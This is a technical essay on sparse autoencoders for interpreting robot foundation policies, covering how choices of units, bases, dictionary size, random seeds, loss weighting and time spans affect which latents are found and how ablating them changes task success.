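Suppose a robot's log contains a position with a standard deviation of 0.05 m and a joint velocity with a standard deviation of 1 rad/s, and the two are uncorrelated. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. The variances are 0.0025 and 1, so the first principal component points along velocity and accounts for 99.75% of the total variance. If the log gives position in millimetres instead, its standard deviation is 50 and its variance is 2,500. The first component then points along position and accounts for 99.96%, although the robot moved in the same way. Even if the two had a correlation of 0.5, the first component would tilt only 1.4 degrees away from velocity in the first case and 0.6 degrees away from position in the second.

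Squared reconstruction error has the same weakness. A position error of one centimetre adds 0.0001 to the total error if position is in metres and 100 if it is in millimetres, while a velocity error of 0.1 rad/s adds 0.01 either way. A dictionary trained on the raw log would therefore neglect position when the log uses metres and velocity when it uses millimetres.

The usual way to compare variables with different units is to divide each by its standard deviation. This removes the units but assumes that one standard deviation matters equally for every variable. If an arm hardly moved along one axis in the recordings, for example, dividing by that tiny spread makes sensor noise look as large as a real movement along another axis.

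SAEs usually work on hidden activations, which a change of input units need not affect. If the input changes from metres to millimetres, a first layer with weights a thousand times smaller produces the same activations, although training from scratch might not arrive at those weights. But activations also have their own scales, and researchers have to decide how to handle them. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object to dividing each entry of a language model's activation by its own standard deviation, because the entries of the residual stream are arbitrary coordinates. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* instead subtracts the average activation at each token position and then multiplies all entries by one common factor, which doesn't favour any axis.

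Changing from time to frequency is a rotation if scaled suitably, so it preserves squared error and the variance along each principal component, but it changes which signals are sparse. A steady hum is non-zero at almost every time step but at only one frequency, while a click is non-zero at one time step but at all frequencies.

Changing from joint angles to the hand's position is more drastic because it isn't linear. For an arm that has two 0.3-metre links and moves in a plane, the hand's horizontal position is

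0.3 cos a + 0.3 cos(a + b)

where a is the shoulder angle and b the elbow angle. A straight line in joint angles generally becomes a curve in space. A linear probe may therefore recover the hand's position from a layer and fail on the joint angles, or the reverse, even if the layer contains enough information to compute both.

### When a layer's own axes are special

A layer has a privileged basis if the form of its computation singles out certain directions, to paraphrase *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025). The most common cause is a nonlinearity that acts on each entry separately. ReLU, for example, turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activation by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Applying ReLU in the rotated axes gives a different result, so the layer's original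 axes are a privileged basis.

If only linear maps read a layer, any rotation of its coordinates works as well as the original. Suppose R is a rotation and the next layer multiplies the activation h by W. Replacing h with Rh and W with WRᵀ gives WRᵀRh = Wh, the same output. The residual stream of a transformer comes close to this case, since the other components mostly read from it and write to it through matrices. The hidden layers inside those components apply a nonlinearity to each entry separately. Single neurons are therefore reasonable candidates for features in a small walking controller with such a nonlinearity at every hidden layer, but there is no particular reason to expect a single entry in the residual stream of a VLA to be a feature.

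Two experiments support this account. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) trained a small digit classifier with a 24-neuron layer, applying the nonlinearity along 48 directions other than the neurons. After training, the activations lined up with those directions and not with the neurons. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) rotated layers of image classifiers and counted how many units still matched a recognisable concept. Rotation reduced interpretability in a standard ResNet-50, where a ReLU follows the layer. It made no difference in a version without that ReLU or in ConvNeXt, which also lacks one there. But these two networks had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so removing the nonlinearity did not make the other directions easier to interpret.

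A privileged basis may differ between networks. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that trained networks could not be made insensitive to rotation without extra error, and that this error was larger in later layers. It also reports that neurons from separately trained networks matched each other no better than neurons from untrained ones, except in the narrowest networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that neurons in vision networks corresponded across architectures more closely than chance would predict. Both results may be right, because the second paper used rotated axes as its baseline rather than untrained networks. Either way, a label for neuron 212 in one robot policy may not apply to neuron 212 in another.

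Every rotation of the coordinates inside a BSF block is equally good. This isn't true of an SAE, because it selects latents one number at a time. The principal components used as axes in plots of blocks depend on the activations in the sample, so naming each one would be a mistake.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

An SAE can learn directions that don't align with any single neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs learn the same directions each time, using one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two differed only in the seed, which sets the random starting weights.

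Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions matched it to the same partner, with both cosines at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met this standard, and 30% did in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

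Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Many of these latents had clear meanings. One, for example, was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Agreement fell when the researchers added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training.

Latents in very small dictionaries match much better across runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with 15 latents, of which an average of 93.3% matched between pairs of five runs. For larger dictionaries, the amount of data matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million activations. After 5 million activations,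 reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents matched. After 50 million, 29% did. The robot dictionaries in the previous section were trained on about 52 million activations. The 29% figure may not apply to them, because robot recordings are surely more repetitive than web text and their training made ten passes through the data. Still, good reconstruction after that much training doesn't show that another run would find the same latents.

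Some of the instability is harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. Most latents recurred in either nearly every run or almost none. Removing unstable latents hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. The unstable latents from different runs also spanned similar subspaces, which suggests that the SAEs divided the same region differently. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subspaces took up around 60% of the layer's dimensions, and large subspaces overlap easily.

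Such ambiguity is expected for continuous quantities. Four directions spaced 90 degrees apart reconstruct every wrist angle on the circle exactly, but so do the same four directions turned by 45 degrees. Each direction in one dictionary has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the nearest direction in the other. The activations provide no basis for preferring either dictionary, so the one learned depends on the random seed. A two-dimensional block would represent the same plane in both runs, though its internal axes could still differ.

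### No canonical list of latents

Even a perfectly repeatable dictionary might not contain the right units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

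Stitching tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by inserting latents from a larger SAE into it. On GPT-2, many latents with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Other latents made reconstruction worse when added because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, but they could replace groups of similar latents in it.

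One way to test whether an SAE's latents are atomic is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. In one such test, the second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Training for sparsity encourages an SAE to combine features in this way. Suppose that objects come in three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any object if two are active at once, but nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active latent per object. A larger SAE has room for all nine and can use them to make its activations sparser, even though "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

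Similarly, for a robot, a large dictionary could have separate latents for "gripper closed on the left" and "gripper closed on the right", while a small one could have a single latent for "gripper closed". Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionary size is a subjective choice and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. Paulo and Belrose likewise see an SAE as a useful way of dividing up activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

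### Should consistency be a standard?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this gives up too early. They want researchers to report how well independent runs agree, just as they report reconstruction error, and they propose a score for it:

PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

Here aᵢ is a decoder direction from one run, a′ₘ₍ᵢ₎ is its partner in the other, n is the number of latents, and the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings m. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored about 0.80.

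This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. If half of all pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only 50% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and chose the settings with the highest agreement for each type of SAE, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical one. The results do conflict on architecture, since Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung cite a suggestion that part of this disagreement comes from different numbers of dead latents, which are never active.

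The theoretical case for consistency depends on the spark condition. A dictionary A meets this condition at sparsity k if no two different codes with at most k active entries give the same activation (Af = Af′ implies f = f′). If two dictionaries both meet it and reconstruct sufficiently varied data exactly, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their entries. But the condition fails if three latents lie in one plane and k is at least 2, because some combination of two of them then equals a multiple of the third. An SAE that tiles a circle has latents arranged this way, so the guarantee does not cover the continuous features that matter most in sensor data.

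Agreement between runs was also higher for more common features. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common, which is a problem for studying a robot's rare failures. Runs can also disagree even when they recover the true features. On synthetic data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents scored 0.95 against the true directions but only 0.77 against each other, because the spare latents ended up with different directions in each run.

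Against the objection that a pragmatic decomposition is good enough, Song and colleagues argue that stable parts would make it far more useful. They accept single runs for exploration, but not as support for claims about causes or safety. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss, which seems right as a minimum. But comparing seeds can only expose features that depend on the seed. Two SAEs may agree because they share the same bias, and adding more seeds would not reveal that.

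### Archetypal SAEs

One way to make runs agree is to restrict the directions an SAE may choose. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WC

The rows of C are representative activations, in practice 32,000 cluster centres. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of these activations. A relaxed version, D = WC + Λ, lets each entry move a limited distance from its average. Without these limits, an SAE may pick a direction that no activation takes, and we may then learn nothing about the network by editing along it.

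On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine between matched entries in different runs was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for a relaxed archetypal SAE. They explained 89.5% and 89.3% of the variance, respectively. Instability therefore occurs in vision models as well as language models, and the archetypal restriction appeared to greatly reduce it with almost no loss of explained variance.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that it did not. The archetypal dictionaries were identical before training began, because each entry started at a cluster centre and the centres were the same in every run. The ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. When Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on Pythia 160M with random starts for both kinds, they found that the restriction slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between runs (one minus the cosine) was about 0.35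 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in the measure. If all activations share a large mean, they lie in similar directions from the origin. The average cosine between cluster centres in DINOv2 was 0.30, but it fell to almost exactly zero once the mean was subtracted. Fel and colleagues describe a preprocessing step that would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung could not find it in the public code.

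The criticism about starting points is convincing, so we can learn little from the 0.93 about whether the directions are real. But the criticism doesn't apply to another test, in which Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object had its own latent. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached an average accuracy of 94%, and the TopK SAE 81%. Staying close to the data may therefore be useful even if it does not make independent runs converge.

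### Building in known symmetries

Researchers can choose coordinates on a firmer basis by starting from something they know about the data. If rotating a microscope image by 90 degrees doesn't change what kind of cell it shows, a dictionary shouldn't need a new latent for every orientation. An ordinary SAE usually does need new latents, because the rotated image produces a different activation.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the feature from the turn. They write ψ(x) for the activation on input x and g for a transformation of the input, such as a quarter turn, and assume

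ψ(gx) ≈ ρ(g)ψ(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) ρ(g)dᵢ

When the input rotates, the strengths zᵢ stay the same and a single matrix ρ(g) moves all the directions dᵢ. An SAE learns to give every rotated version of an image the same code. Separately, a matrix M learns to predict the activation ψ after p quarter turns by minimising ‖ψ(gᵖx) − Mᵖψ(x)‖².

The assumption held well for simple shapes. In a convolutional network, M explained 99% of the variance in the activations of rotated images, compared with 18% for a baseline that assumed no change. In a vision transformer the figures were 98% and 95%, so most of its activation hardly depended on orientation. For a network trained on blood cells, the figures were 88% and 78%.

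The researchers then trained probes on the SAEs' outputs to classify shapes, galaxies and blood cells. Probes on equivariant SAEs were the most accurate in all three cases, although these SAEs generally reconstructed the three networks' activations less well than ordinary SAEs did. This is further evidence against ranking dictionaries by reconstruction error. But the labels for galaxies and cells do not depend on orientation, so the test favours codes that do not vary with it.

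The method covers finite sets of rotations and reflections, but not yet continuous rotation. The tests on trained networks used only quarter turns and reflections. Robots rarely have such exact symmetries. Turning a table and everything on it around the robot's base leaves the geometry of a reach unchanged, but it alters the camera's view and may push a joint past its limit. A researcher who imposed the symmetry anyway would hide those differences.

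*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) builds in shifts rather than rotations. Each concept's code is a map over the image or signal rather than a single number. The decoder slides each concept's pattern across its map and adds up the results, doing this calculation in the frequency domain. Training limits the number of active concepts and the number of places where each one appears.

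When a handwritten digit moved across the frame, an ordinary SAE kept switching to different latents. The new SAE kept the same concepts active and moved the peaks in their maps, even though it was trained on each frame as a separate image. Its code therefore preserves an object's position, which a robot needs in order to reach for the object. Because the SAE's concepts are functions rather than lists of pixel values, it also works at resolutions it never saw in training. That would be useful for sensors with different sampling rates, but the experiments used images.

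### Weighting errors by their effect on the output

Another principled choice is to weight errors by how much they affect the rest of the network. The plain loss ‖h − ĥ‖² weights errors equally in every direction, even if the next layers respond strongly to one direction and not at all to another. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* derives an alternative from the policy's actions.

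Let e = h − ĥ be the error, and let g be the gradient of the log-likelihood of the policy's action with respect to the activation. The gradient gives the change in log-likelihood per unit of change in each entry of h. Replacing h with ĥ therefore changes the log-likelihood by about −g·e. Its square is (g·e)² = eᵀggᵀe, and averaging over N recorded gradients gives

average of (gₙ·e)² = eᵀFe, with F = (1/N) Σ gₙgₙᵀ

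F is called the empirical Fisher matrix. An error in a direction that never affects the action costs nothing, so F alone would let the dictionary ignore such directions completely. To prevent this, the researchers add a small amount of the plain loss:

loss = eᵀ(F/λ̄ + δI)e

λ̄ is the average eigenvalue of F, which brings the average weight of the first term to 1. With δ = 0.25, the plain loss makes up one fifth of the total weight. In practice the researchers multiply the activations by the square root of the matrix in brackets, train an ordinary BSF on the result and convert its output back.

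The three-dimensional SAE described at the start had an error of (0.2, 0, −0.15). Its squared length was only 0.0625, but it lay exactly along (4, 0, −3), the direction that the next layer read. If every gradient is (4, 0, −3), the new loss for this error is 0.203. For a perpendicular error of the same length, the loss is 0.016, about a thirteenth as much.

The Fisher term also doesn't depend on the choice of units. If a quantity is recorded in millimetres instead of metres, errors become a thousand times larger and gradients a thousand times smaller, so g·e stays the same. The plain term brings back some dependence on units, but it is needed so that no direction is ignored.

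On MolmoAct2, the weighting made reconstruction worse, but, as intended, replacing activations with reconstructions changed the likelihood of the recorded actions less than without the weighting. In tests on single blocks, weighted blocks predicted the robot's state and progress at least as well as plain ones, and removing them moved the predicted hand position at least as much.

Steering gave mixed results. Weighted blocks did somewhat better than plain ones at the image patches, and with fewer blocks. At the noun, they recovered 78.9% of the effect of full activation patching, against 83.8% for plain blocks, and in 2 of the 52 comparisons the search found no set of weighted blocks that worked. At the action readout, they recovered 83.9% against 99.7%. This larger shortfall is surprising because the readout is the site closest to the action, where a loss based on actions should help most.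 One possible reason is that F averages gradients over many tokens, while the readout edit changes only one.

Because F is an average, it also gives little weight to directions that matter only in rare situations, such as an emergency stop, and to information that the policy encodes but does not currently use. This is sensible for predicting ordinary behaviour, but the plain loss may be better for finding out what information a policy encodes.

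### Does π0.5 have a Cartesian feature?

One block in π0.5 shows how hard it is to distinguish the coordinates a network uses from those an analyst chooses. The policy receives the robot's state as joint angles, but when the researchers coloured the block's codes by the hand's x, y and z position, the colours changed in an orderly way. They call this notable because the policy doesn't receive those coordinates explicitly.

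π0.5 could estimate the hand's position from the camera images, which show the hand, without converting joint angles into positions in space. This is the simpler explanation, and it is consistent with where the block is active. Most of its activity is at image positions, particularly unused ones near the robot's base, where the network appears to store information.

Another problem is that the plot used as evidence for a Cartesian frame shows a single episode, in which the hand follows one path. Along one path, position, joint angles and elapsed time all change together, so colouring the codes by joint angle might have looked just as orderly. Over short movements, position and joint angles are also nearly linear functions of each other. If a 0.5-metre link swings from 30 to 50 degrees above the horizontal, its tip rises by 133 millimetres, and at the halfway angle its height differs from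 a straight-line estimate by only 5 millimetres, which is too little to see in a coloured plot.

Data from many episodes could show whether the block's code represents hand position or joint angles. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand still while its elbow moves. If the code stayed the same during such a movement, that would favour hand position, and if it changed with the elbow, that would favour joint angles. Moving the camera while the arm stayed still would show whether the code describes position relative to the robot or to the image.

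A clear result in favour of hand position would suggest that the block represents where the hand is, but it would not show that the network uses the x, y and z axes that the researchers chose for the plot. Any rotation of the block's code works equally well, so a code that is linear in x, y and z is also linear in any other set of straight axes.

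## The time span of a feature

In text, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on particular words, which a researcher can count. A robot's grasp is harder to count because the gripper closes within a few time steps, stays closed for many more and then opens, and a latent may be active during any part of this. Researchers have to choose a unit of time before they can say how often the latent was active or whether it was active at the right moment.

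### One grasp in six units

Suppose a robot picks up a cup and puts it down within 40 time steps. The gripper closes at step 10 and opens at step 25. A made-up "holding" latent has a strength of 1 from step 10 to step 24 and 0 otherwise.

| Unit | Definition | How the holding latent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | One reading of the sensors and one motor command | Active in 15 of 40 steps |
| Patch | One square of one camera image | Active 60 times, if four patches show the closed gripper at each of the 15 steps |
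| Action chunk | A run of future commands that the network produces in one pass | Active in 2 of 5 chunks, if a chunk has eight commands |
| Gait phase | Part of a walking robot's stride, such as a foot's time on the ground | No count for a single grasp, though "holding" would be a similar phase if the robot moved cup after cup |
| Event | A recurring key moment, with a few steps on either side | Switches on at one event (the grasp) and off at another (the release) |
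| Episode | One complete attempt at a task | Active once, with an average strength of 0.375 |

These counts support different conclusions. The fifteen active steps are not fifteen independent examples of holding, because they all come from one grasp and are nearly identical. The episode average would be the same if the latent had a strength of 15 at a single step and 0 elsewhere, or 0.375 at every step. The averages for the five chunks are 0, 0.875, 1, 0 and 0, which show that the grasp began in the second chunk but not at which step.

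Chunks also make it unclear which moment an activation belongs to. π0.5 produces 50 commands in one pass, so the activation for the last one describes a movement 49 steps in the future. Jin and colleagues therefore assign each action position to the step its command is meant for. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) keeps a separate code for every position within a single time step, because the policy represents the instruction at the word positions, the scene at the image patches and the coming movement at the action positions. When the gripper is about to close on a bowl, the latents that track the closure are active at the action positions.

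### Averaging over an action chunk

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested whether policies need the differences between positions. They trained two types of SAE on five VLAs. The per-token SAE encodes each position separately. The mean-pooled SAE encodes the average activation over all positions and copies the single reconstruction back to every position. If half of a chunk had the activation (1, 0) for "close" and the other half (0, 1) for "open", every position would receive roughly (0.5, 0.5).

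The researchers then ran each policy while replacing the original activations with their reconstructions, one layer at a time. The table gives success rates averaged over layers, mostly on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each. The last column shows results for a third type of SAE, whose training loss favours slow change.

| Model | Untouched policy | Per-token | Mean-pooled | Slow-change |
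|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action part) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% |

Pooling almost completely disabled π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs. This happened on π0.5 even though the pooled SAEs had a normalised error of at most 0.05. The result on π0.5 also held with 32 or 128 active latents instead of 64. Per-token SAEs did better than pooled ones in all 16 comparisons, with an overall success rate of 65.4% against 2.7%.

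Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT store at each position how far the movement has progressed, while the other three models have nearly the same activation at every position. That would explain why pooling made no difference to SmolVLA, but not why it helped X-VLA. Pooling may have helped X-VLA because an average is easier to reconstruct. At X-VLA's first layer, the reconstruction error was 0.006 with pooling and 0.010 without.

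The right unit also varies within a model. In the vision-language part of π0.5, pooled SAEs preserved 60% to 85% success at the last four layers and none at layers 0 to 12. X-VLA still worked with pooling at its action positions, but not at the words of its instruction. To test the instruction words, the researchers replaced them with filler and added the difference between the true instruction and the filler to the activations. The robot then completed the chosen task in 50 of 90 episodes, compared with 54 with a per-token SAE at the same layer and 2 with a mean-pooled SAE.

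Adding only the SAE's change to the original activations avoids much of the damage from pooling. In single comparisons, this raised success with a pooled SAE from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. There is no such result for π0.5.

Replacement worked well on average for GR00T and X-VLA, so the starting values of 2% and 3.3% in these comparisons must come from unusually bad settings. It is also unclear exactly what the researchers added. Under the usual formula for adding only the change, an unedited code adds nothing, so any SAE would restore the policy's normal success. But they say the choice of write-back makes no difference to per-token SAEs, which suggests that they added the gap between the reconstructed average and the true average. Each position would then keep its own deviation from the average, and the recovery would show that pooling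 had hurt performance by erasing those deviations.

### A loss that favours slow change

Instead of averaging, one can keep a code for every position and train neighbouring codes to be alike. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed this for language models. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a latent for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a latent for plural nouns should come and go. Their loss compares each code z with the code one token earlier:

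L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ⁱ) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜⁱ, zₜ₋₁ʲ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, and i and j index the N examples in a batch. The loss falls when a code resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the predecessors of other examples. A second term does the same in the other direction. Without the comparison to other examples, the SAE could minimize the loss by giving every token the same code. Bhalla and colleagues apply the loss to only a fifth of the latents and leave the rest free to change quickly.

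For robots, Grant and colleagues compared the same action position at consecutive time steps. The average cosine similarity between adjacent codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997, equivalent to the angle between them falling from about 31 degrees to 4. Success rates were lower than with ordinary per-token SAEs on all five models. For π0.5, the largest drop was in LIBERO-10, the suite with the longest tasks, where success fell from 70.3% to 46.7%. The researchers attribute the drop in success to nearly identical codes losing information about how far the movement has progressed, which later layers need.

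Loss of timing explains the drop in performance better on some models than on others. Reconstruction error rose from 0.002 to 0.108 on SmolVLA and from 0.072 to 0.342 on OpenVLA-OFT, so poor reconstruction could account for the drop on both. Adjacent codes on OpenVLA-OFT also reached a similarity of only 0.717, which further weakens the timing explanation for that model. On π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T, the error stayed below 0.03, so loss of timing is a better explanation, although GR00T dropped only about four points. The test was also harsher than the original method because it applied the loss term to all latents and used the published weight of 1.0 without tuning it. The results are therefore a stronger reason to avoid this recipe on robots than to reject slow latents in general.

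Slow latents helped in a study of video. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the image model DINOv2 and the video model VideoMAE. Ordinary latents flickered, with a correlation between consecutive frames of 0.277 on DINOv2, compared with 0.435 for the raw activations. A strong slow-change loss, combined with a grouping of the latents, raised the latents' correlation to 0.462 but worsened reconstruction. With the best configurations, action classification was 3.9 percentage points more accurate than with the raw activations.

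The robot and video results are compatible because the tasks differ. A classifier gives a whole clip one label, such as "pushing something from left to right", which stays the same even if the code does not preserve exactly when the push began. A policy, by contrast, has to issue a new command at every step.

This flicker can make event counts wrong. TopK selects latents separately for each patch in each frame, so a latent for a hand pushing an object can be active in frame 3, missing in frame 4 and back in frame 6. If the holding latent dropped out for one step, a simple count would give two grasps instead of one. The gap would come from competition between latents in the SAE and would not require any change in the policy.

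*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a separate timescale λ for each latent. The method multiplies every change in a latent's state by 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.9 the state moves a tenth as far per token as it would at λ = 0. The tests used language models. The paper notes that the slow latents are smooth partly by construction, so a smooth trace from such an SAE is weak evidence that the network's own variable is slow.

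### Finding events in the motion of the hand

Jin and colleagues use events as their unit and define them without looking at the SAE. Their procedure has four steps.

The first step finds key moments in an episode using an algorithm called Automatic Waypoint Extraction, which looks for the fewest points on the hand's path such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed tolerance of the path. A straight reach needs only its two ends, and a sharp turn adds a waypoint. Episodes averaged about four waypoints in three of the four LIBERO suites and six or seven in LIBERO-10.

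The second step groups waypoints from different episodes of the same task. The researchers describe each waypoint by five camera frames around it, the position of the hand, the state of the gripper and the progress of the episode, because position alone can't distinguish a grasp from a release in almost the same place. Images have the most weight and progress the least. The researchers then discard groups that appear in fewer than half of a task's episodes. The remaining groups are the events. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, 36 of 48 groups remained. A vision-language model gives OpenVLA's events short names such as "releasing", but the names don't affect the scores.

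The third step scores every latent against every event. It takes the latent's strength from five steps before the waypoint to five steps after it and compares this trace with three templates:

- The pulse peaks at the waypoint and falls off on both sides, as for a brief recognition of contact.
- The step-up is low before the waypoint and high from then on, as when a gripper closes and stays closed.
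- The step-down is the reverse.

Each template q has an average of zero and a length of 1. The score for a waypoint at time t is

score = max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ))

where z is the latent's strength and δ runs from −5 to 5. At the grasp in the made-up episode, the holding latent scores 1.65 on the step-up template, 0.26 on the pulse and 0 on the step-down. At the release it scores 1.65 on the step-down. A latent with strengths 1, 2 and 1 at steps 9 to 11 scores 1.68 on the pulse at the grasp. A latent that stays at 3 throughout the episode scores 0 on all three templates, although it is by far the most active. The researchers average the scores over waypoints within an episode, keep the best template, and then average over episodes and events.

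In the last step, they remove high-scoring latents from the running policy and measure how often it still succeeds. They compare these latents with three other selections: those with the highest average strength near events, those with the highest average strength over the whole task, and a random sample of latents that are active at least occasionally.

### Success under reconstruction

We learn little from removing a latent from an SAE's code if the SAE has already lost what the policy needs. This happened when unedited reconstructions replaced OpenVLA's activations. Jin and colleagues ran the same test on π0.5. The table compares the two policies, with a range over four layers for each of π0.5's two parts.

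| Site | Variance explained | Success, untouched | Success under reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

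An SAE that explained 99.9% of the variance stopped OpenVLA completely, while one that explained 95.9% did no measurable harm to π0.5.

The researchers attribute the difference to the form of the output. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so a small error in an early layer can change which bin the model picks. The resulting movement changes the next camera image, so errors build up over the episode. Most failed runs ended with commands close to zero. Once the robot stood still, the camera image stopped changing, and nothing in the input could restart the movement. π0.5 produces continuous commands, which small errors change only slightly.

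Grant and colleagues support this account. They also found no success with SAEs in OpenVLA except at its last layer, whereas OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same 7-billion-parameter backbone, reached 99.2% in one setting and 80.1% on average. But OpenVLA-OFT also produces eight actions in a single pass instead of generating tokens one at a time, so the two models differ in more than their use of bins.

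Bins can't fully explain the failure. A shift to the neighbouring bin changes a command by only about 0.4% of its range, so the errors must either cause larger jumps or accumulate over many steps. The SAEs may also contribute to the failure. In OpenVLA's later layers, only 3% to 8% of the latents were ever active, which suggests that a few large directions dominate the variance and that the SAEs miss the rest. But this can't explain the failure at layer 0, where 94% of the latents were active.

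### Removing event latents

Jin and colleagues then set one latent at a time to zero for the whole episode and added only the resulting change to the activation. This table shows the average success rates.

| Site | Highest event scores | Most active near events | Most active overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
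| π0.5, action expert | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the latents with the highest event scores mattered much more than the most active ones, so a latent's timing clearly added information beyond its level of activity. The action expert of π0.5 provides no such evidence, because removing almost any highly active latent made the policy fail, whether or not the latent changed at events. The policy evidently depends on these latents, but that doesn't mean they represent events.

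Several later checks suggest a weaker link between latents and particular events. The researchers took 30 events from LIBERO-10 for each model, found the top latent for each event, and suppressed it on both the event's original task and a different task. On OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. On π0.5, with milder suppression, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. The latents therefore seem to contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching or releasing.

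The effect also didn't depend much on using an SAE. In the action expert, weakening the selected latent by 40% reduced success from 99% to 77%. An equally large edit along a principal component reduced it to 79.5%, and one along a single entry of the activation reduced it to 83%. None of these edits had a clear effect on OpenVLA. SAEs trained with different seeds shared at most two of their five top-ranked latents, but removing each SAE's own top latents from the action expert always cut success by at least 67 percentage points.

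Amplifying latents produced similarly mixed results. Increasing one latent's strength by half made π0.5 lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and amplifying another added 7.2 centimetres on a second task, with no failures. But the first latent came from the random sample. In a follow-up on new starting positions, amplifying a latent chosen by event score increased the bowl's lift by 0.9 centimetres, which was 2.2 centimetres more than a random latent did. For a milk carton, the chosen latent had no advantage over a random one.

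The length of the edit matters as much as the choice of latent. In 12 tasks, the researchers suppressed an event latent in π0.5's action expert for different periods, starting from positions where the untouched policy had succeeded:

| Period of suppression | Success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before normal completion | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps | 71.1% |
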